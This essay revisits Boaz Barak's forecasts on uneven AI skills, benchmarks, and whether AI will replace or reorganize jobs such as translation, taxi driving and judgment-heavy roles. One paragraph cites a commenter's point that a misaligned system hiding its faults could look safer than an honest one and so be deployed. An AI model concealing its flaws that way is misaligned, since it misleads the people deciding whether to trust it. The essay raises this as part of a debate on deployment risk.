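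A small example shows how that is consistent with the later essay. Suppose three successive models score (5, 2), (8, 3) and (12, 4) on mathematics and design, while a person scores (4, 6). Each model beats the previous one at both skills, so a single number can rank the models. But all three are incomparable to the person, who is worse at mathematics and better at design. That changes only when a model also matches or beats the person at design, for example by scoring (20, 7).

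His November 2025 essay, *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, is harder to reconcile with the 2023 view. Barak was struck by how closely a sigmoid fits METR's data on success and task length. He adopted Jacob Hilton's comparison of task length to a chess rating, in which a model has a 50% chance of "winning" against a task with the same rating. Taken literally, this means that every model is less likely to succeed at tasks that take people longer. GPT-4's results in 2023 contradict this, since it did well on exams that take hours but failed at a game that takes a minute.

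The rule works better for METR's tasks because most of them come from software and related fields. In about half of the 22 job families in the MIT study, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between a task's length and a model's success. Barak's Elo analogy is therefore a useful summary of one kind of work. It would contradict his 2023 view only if he extended it to all work, which he comes close to doing later in the essay.

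### Recent tests

The clearest recent evidence against a single scale comes from Epoch AI, whose index has Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top with nearly equal scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, a gap that their index scores did not predict. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

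These few tasks come from one research group, so another employer might find a different gap, but the pattern of failures is probably more general. In the October version of the test, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that required judgment. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

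Models also show uneven strengths on another benchmark, GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence for the other side. It is a set of interactive puzzles in unfamiliar environments that players must explore to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. Six months later, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, and in November ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the clearest human advantages over AI disappeared within a year of the test's release.

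The perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which, according to MindStudio, preserves a model's reasoning between steps. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for Claude Fable 5.2. So even on one test, the ranking of two models can depend on the setup. But even 70% is a huge rise from under 1% eight months earlier. The rise fits Barak's expectation that individual skills would appear quickly once compute passed a threshold, but it calls into question how long a particular human advantage will last.

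### How long the gaps last

A single scale may be good enough even if Barak is right about skill profiles. If AI goes from worse than people to better than people at nearly everything within a few years, its mix of strengths and weaknesses won't last long, and a rough date for that change is most of what we need to know.

The length of this stage depends on how much the compute AI needs to pass people varies between skills, and on how fast compute grows. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much compute, or four orders of magnitude more, to pass people at the last important skill as at the first. At Barak's 2023 rate of 5 to 10 years per order of magnitude, the stage lasts 20 to 40 years. At the recent rate of about one order of magnitude of effective compute per year, it lasts four years. For it to last 20 years at that rate, the skills would have to span 20 orders of magnitude, or some of them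 would have to depend on something other than compute.

In a similar calculation in his 2025 essay, Barak supposed that in some industry the fraction of tasks that take a person at least a time T shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Each doubling of AI's time horizon then halves the fraction of tasks it cannot do. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI goes from being able to do half of the industry's tasks to about 97% (31/32) in two years. Barak called this assumption extremely aggressive and "not really justified", and the calculation ignores the time firms need to adopt the technology. But if it were even roughly right, it would leave little room for the long incomparable period he predicted in 2023.

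The MIT study suggests a slower transition. Mertens and colleagues found that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so four halvings would take about nine to eleven years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Barak counts the tasks a model can do and the study counts acceptable answers. A decade of mixed abilities is long enough to matter a great deal to workers, though much shorter than Barak's original rate implied.

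A longer period now depends mostly on skills that more compute may not improve at the same rate, such as taste, choosing what to work on and noticing one's own mistakes. Hong found that models tended to settle for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. These weaknesses may be as temporary as the weakness on ARC-AGI-3, though they are harder to train away when a computer can't check the answer.

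## Will AI replace workers or change their work?

In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak expected AI to raise productivity significantly, "maybe even radically", without producing drop-in replacements for human workers. As evidence of productivity gains, he cited an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in which ChatGPT helped professionals write faster and better. Replacement is harder because a firm can't simply give an employee's job to an AI system that drafts very well but has poor judgment. The firm has to divide the work differently, perhaps by having the system write and people check, and that takes time.

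Barak thought that after a demonstration that AI can do 90% of a job's tasks, it would still take a long time for AI to be widely used in that job. He mentioned "a decade or two", and did not expect the change to be painless. People work for about 40 years, so someone who enters an occupation at 25 could see it transformed by 45.

### Translators

Barak considered translation arguably the field most ripe for an AI takeover. Its inputs and outputs are text, developers have plenty of examples to train on, and Google Translate has existed since 2006. Yet humans were still working as translators in 2023, when the journalist Timothy Lee interviewed several for Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*. Lee found rapid growth in hybrid services, in which a machine writes a first draft and a person corrects it. These cost about 40% less than ordinary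 translation, so customers ordered more. Between 2010 and 2021, the number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose 19%, to 69,400, while their median pay fell 8% after inflation.

Humans kept doing most legal translation because mistakes are expensive and the right word depends on the legal system. A translator in Spain told Lee that ChatGPT would translate a legal "trust" as *confianza*, which means trust in the sense of confidence. She knew 20 or 30 ways to translate the legal concept.

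The American figures have since become less encouraging. The official estimate fell by nearly 6%, from 78,300 jobs in 2023 (reported by the trade publication Slator) to 73,900 in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Interpreters and Translators*). The Bureau projects growth of 2% by 2035 and says that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. These totals are a rough guide because they include interpreters, who work with speech. Michigan Public (2024) also warned that the Bureau's series became less reliable for measuring growth after its method changed following 2018.

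Comparisons between places avoid some of these problems. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) describes a study of local US labor markets after Google released its Translate app. Translator employment declined in areas where more people used Google Translate. National translator employment could still grow because demand for translation was rising for other reasons.

The journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗*, reports more detailed figures on how translators work in China, from a talk by Peng Tianyang, the dean of a translation school in Beijing. According to Peng, companies deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks by machine alone and about 40% as machine drafts that people edit. About 99% of professional translators now work with machines in some way. The industry's output fell in 2025, although the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Peng put the number of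 people in the field at about 6.9 million, growing by 0.9% a year.

Barak was right that AI would reorganize translators' work before it eliminated the occupation, but reorganization can also destroy jobs. If editing machine drafts lets a translator handle twice as many words an hour, employment holds up only if customers order twice as many words. If demand stays the same, half the translators could lose their work even if no machine can do everything a translator does.

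### Elevator operators and typists

Barak also quoted the economist James Bessen, who found that automation had apparently eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. Official forecasters still expect occupations to shrink rather than vanish. The steepest decline that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects between 2025 and 2035 is 34.4%, for word processors and typists, according to The News International's *12 jobs AI could wipe out fastest by 2035* (2026).

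Bessen's finding is weaker evidence than it looks. A count of surviving occupations can miss large job losses, because an occupation that shrinks from 100,000 people to 1,000 still exists. Earlier machines also automated a limited range of tasks, so workers could move to the tasks that remained. A system that met Barak's definition of AGI could do many of the tasks that displaced workers might move to.

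### Driverless taxis

Barak used self-driving cars as an example of how long the last few percent can take. He noted that a car may handle 90% or even 99% of situations long before anyone can trust it to drive unsupervised. The car must also use roads designed for human drivers, and its developers can't redesign those roads the way a firm can redesign an office.

Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, has now covered much of that distance. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. Hubbard (2026) uses regulators' data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to estimate that it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, 50% more than a year before. But growth has slowed, and the September figure was only about 8% above April's peak. Waymo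 also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026.

The timing fits Barak's forecast well. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later most cities still have no driverless taxis. The outcome fits less well, because nobody sits in the driver's seat. Waymo removed the driver partly by reorganizing the work, as Barak would expect. In the third quarter, its remote staff helped stopped cars about four times per 100 rides. This saves labor because one remote worker can help many cars in turn, so each taxi doesn't need its own driver for those moments.

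Competition from self-driving cars may already be affecting ride-hailing drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone does not prove that Waymo caused the decline.

### Jobs that need judgment

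Barak thought people might keep some jobs for a different reason. Police officers, lawyers, civil servants and political leaders need judgment or wisdom at least as much as intelligence, and they have to share the values of the society or organization they serve. He wrote that most voters care more about whether a politician shares their values than about competence. Before AI could do such jobs, developers would have to solve the alignment problem and then convince the public that they had. He also doubted that strategic leadership would be one of AI's relative strengths. He concluded that AI would not take over these jobs soon, "and perhaps not at all".

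A LessWrong reader pointed out that an AI must be aligned for its deployment to be a good idea, but the people in charge only have to think it is a good idea for deployment to happen. They could be wrong, and the reader thought this was arguably more likely with a misaligned AI. For example, a system that hides its faults well may look safer than one that is open about them.

This objection is correct, and how much it matters depends on who decides whether to use AI. Voters can refuse to elect a machine, so Barak's argument is strong for elected office. But a department head can give benefit decisions to AI without asking the public, and a company can have AI review its contracts if it accepts the risk. Even an elected leader can follow an AI system's advice on nearly everything. Public distrust may therefore keep a human in the position but preserve little of the human judgment that Barak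 valued.

### "Not at first, but eventually"

The most direct challenge to Barak's economic argument came from another LessWrong comment. Its author agreed that AIs would not be drop-in replacements for workers at first, but wrote that "eventually they will be", probably by the end of the 2020s, and that nothing in the essay justified claiming otherwise.

The commenter was right about "eventually". In Barak's first sketch, AI reaches "arbitrarily high capabilities". If every skill improves with compute, even the slowest to improve will one day pass the human level, and a system at least as good as people at every part of a job could take over that job as it stands. Barak's premises support a delay, but to show that replacement will never come, he would need a skill that no amount of compute can raise to the human level, or a job that people will always reserve for other people. Elsewhere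 in the comments, he claimed only that AI would remain worse than humans at some skills "for a long period of time".

The commenter gave no argument for their date, so it has less support. In November 2026, none of the six models in Epoch AI's test of real work fully met the standard for employees on any task. AI has progressed fast enough since 2023 that it could replace workers in some narrow remote jobs by 2030, but general drop-in replacement by then looks unlikely.

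Barak's argument for a delay has another problem, which the commenter did not mention. Firms need years to reorganize because AI's skills do not match those of the people it works alongside. A true drop-in replacement would use the same email account, documents and meetings as the person before it, so a firm could adopt it without reorganizing. The slow adoption of uneven AI is therefore weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt AI without its weaknesses.

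In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow for reasons that depend less on those weaknesses. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that this last step can go only as fast as people, organizations and laws can change, and goes even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity, which took about forty years to raise factory productivity substantially because owners had to redesign their buildings and production around it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

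Business surveys give them some support. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25% of US workplaces now use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. But that share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Electricity is also an imperfect precedent, because firms can use AI to help plan its adoption, which factory owners could not do with electric motors.

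### Barak's arithmetic in 2025

By November 2025, Barak had calculated how quickly the human share of work might shrink. In his extremely aggressive case, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, AI goes from doing half of an industry's tasks to about 97% of them in two years.

Barak also noted that automation has historically been slow and steady, and suggested it might be more reasonable to assume that AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, AI would take about 29 years to go from doing 50% of tasks to 97%, which is most of a working life.

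Barak then asked how much the remaining tasks would hold back productivity, especially in research and development. He used a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones:

gain = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

Here ρ is the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and λ is AI's productivity on the rest, as a multiple of a person's. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and AI can do nine hours of that work ten times as fast. The AI's part then takes 0.9 hours and the human part still takes one, so the job takes 1.9 hours and productivity rises by a factor of about 5.3. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise productivity by more than a factor of ten, because the hour of human work would remain.

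| Share of tasks AI cannot do (ρ) | Gain if λ = 10 | Gain if λ = 100 | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 3.1% (1/32) | 7.8 | 24.4 | 32 |

Making AI ten times as productive adds almost nothing when it can do only half the tasks, but triples the gain when it can do 97% of them. The model assumes that every task is necessary, so the tasks that need a person limit the gain less if a firm can drop or simplify them.

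A similar limit applies to the whole economy. If an industry makes up a fraction x of GDP, automating it fully can multiply GDP by at most 1/(1 − x). Software is about 2% of the economy, so automating it would raise GDP by at most about 2%. Barak put cognitive labor at 30% or more. At 30%, the maximum gain is about 43%, or roughly 3.6% a year if it happens over a decade. By comparison, US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Barak added that AI could exceed these limits if its discoveries made other industries more productive.

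The formula keeps the central idea of 2023, that people remain valuable because of what AI does badly, but other parts of the 2025 essay differ greatly from it. Barak models AI as a supply of new "workers" whose number and quality each double every year. At that rate, if AI adds the equivalent of 100,000 workers in one year, it adds the equivalent of over 100 million five years later. He concludes that this growth would make AI the dominant source of labor in the United States within a decade. He also thinks that once AI can do a job, the cost of using it for that job might become insignificant within a year.

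Barak admitted that he was "pretty out of [his] depth" in economics, and he left employment out of the essay. Still, measuring AI as a number of workers is odd, given that he thinks AI and human workers are incomparable. In 2023 he expected people to keep an important share of the work for a long time. In 2025 he treated this as an open question that depends on whether the share of tasks AI cannot do shrinks exponentially.

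### Layoffs and hiring

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the trade publication HRD America. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a labor force of roughly 160 million.

The true number could be higher or lower. As Lichtenberg explains, the count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Wilkins (2026) advises caution for this reason in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, noting that there is still little evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive. In another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only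 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so these announcements are a poor measure of what it can do.

Goldman's model gave a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. But the bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

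The effects are clearer among people starting their careers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. We would expect this if firms gave routine tasks to AI and kept experienced staff to check the results. Barak would call that reorganization, though it looks much like replacement to graduates who cannot find a first job.

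None of these figures can settle whether AI systems are drop-in replacements for workers. A layoff is counted the same way whether the employer gave the whole job to AI or divided the work among the remaining staff and their AI tools. Low unemployment is also weak evidence about what comes next. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the AI that firms are adopting now may not affect the unemployment rate until the next recession.
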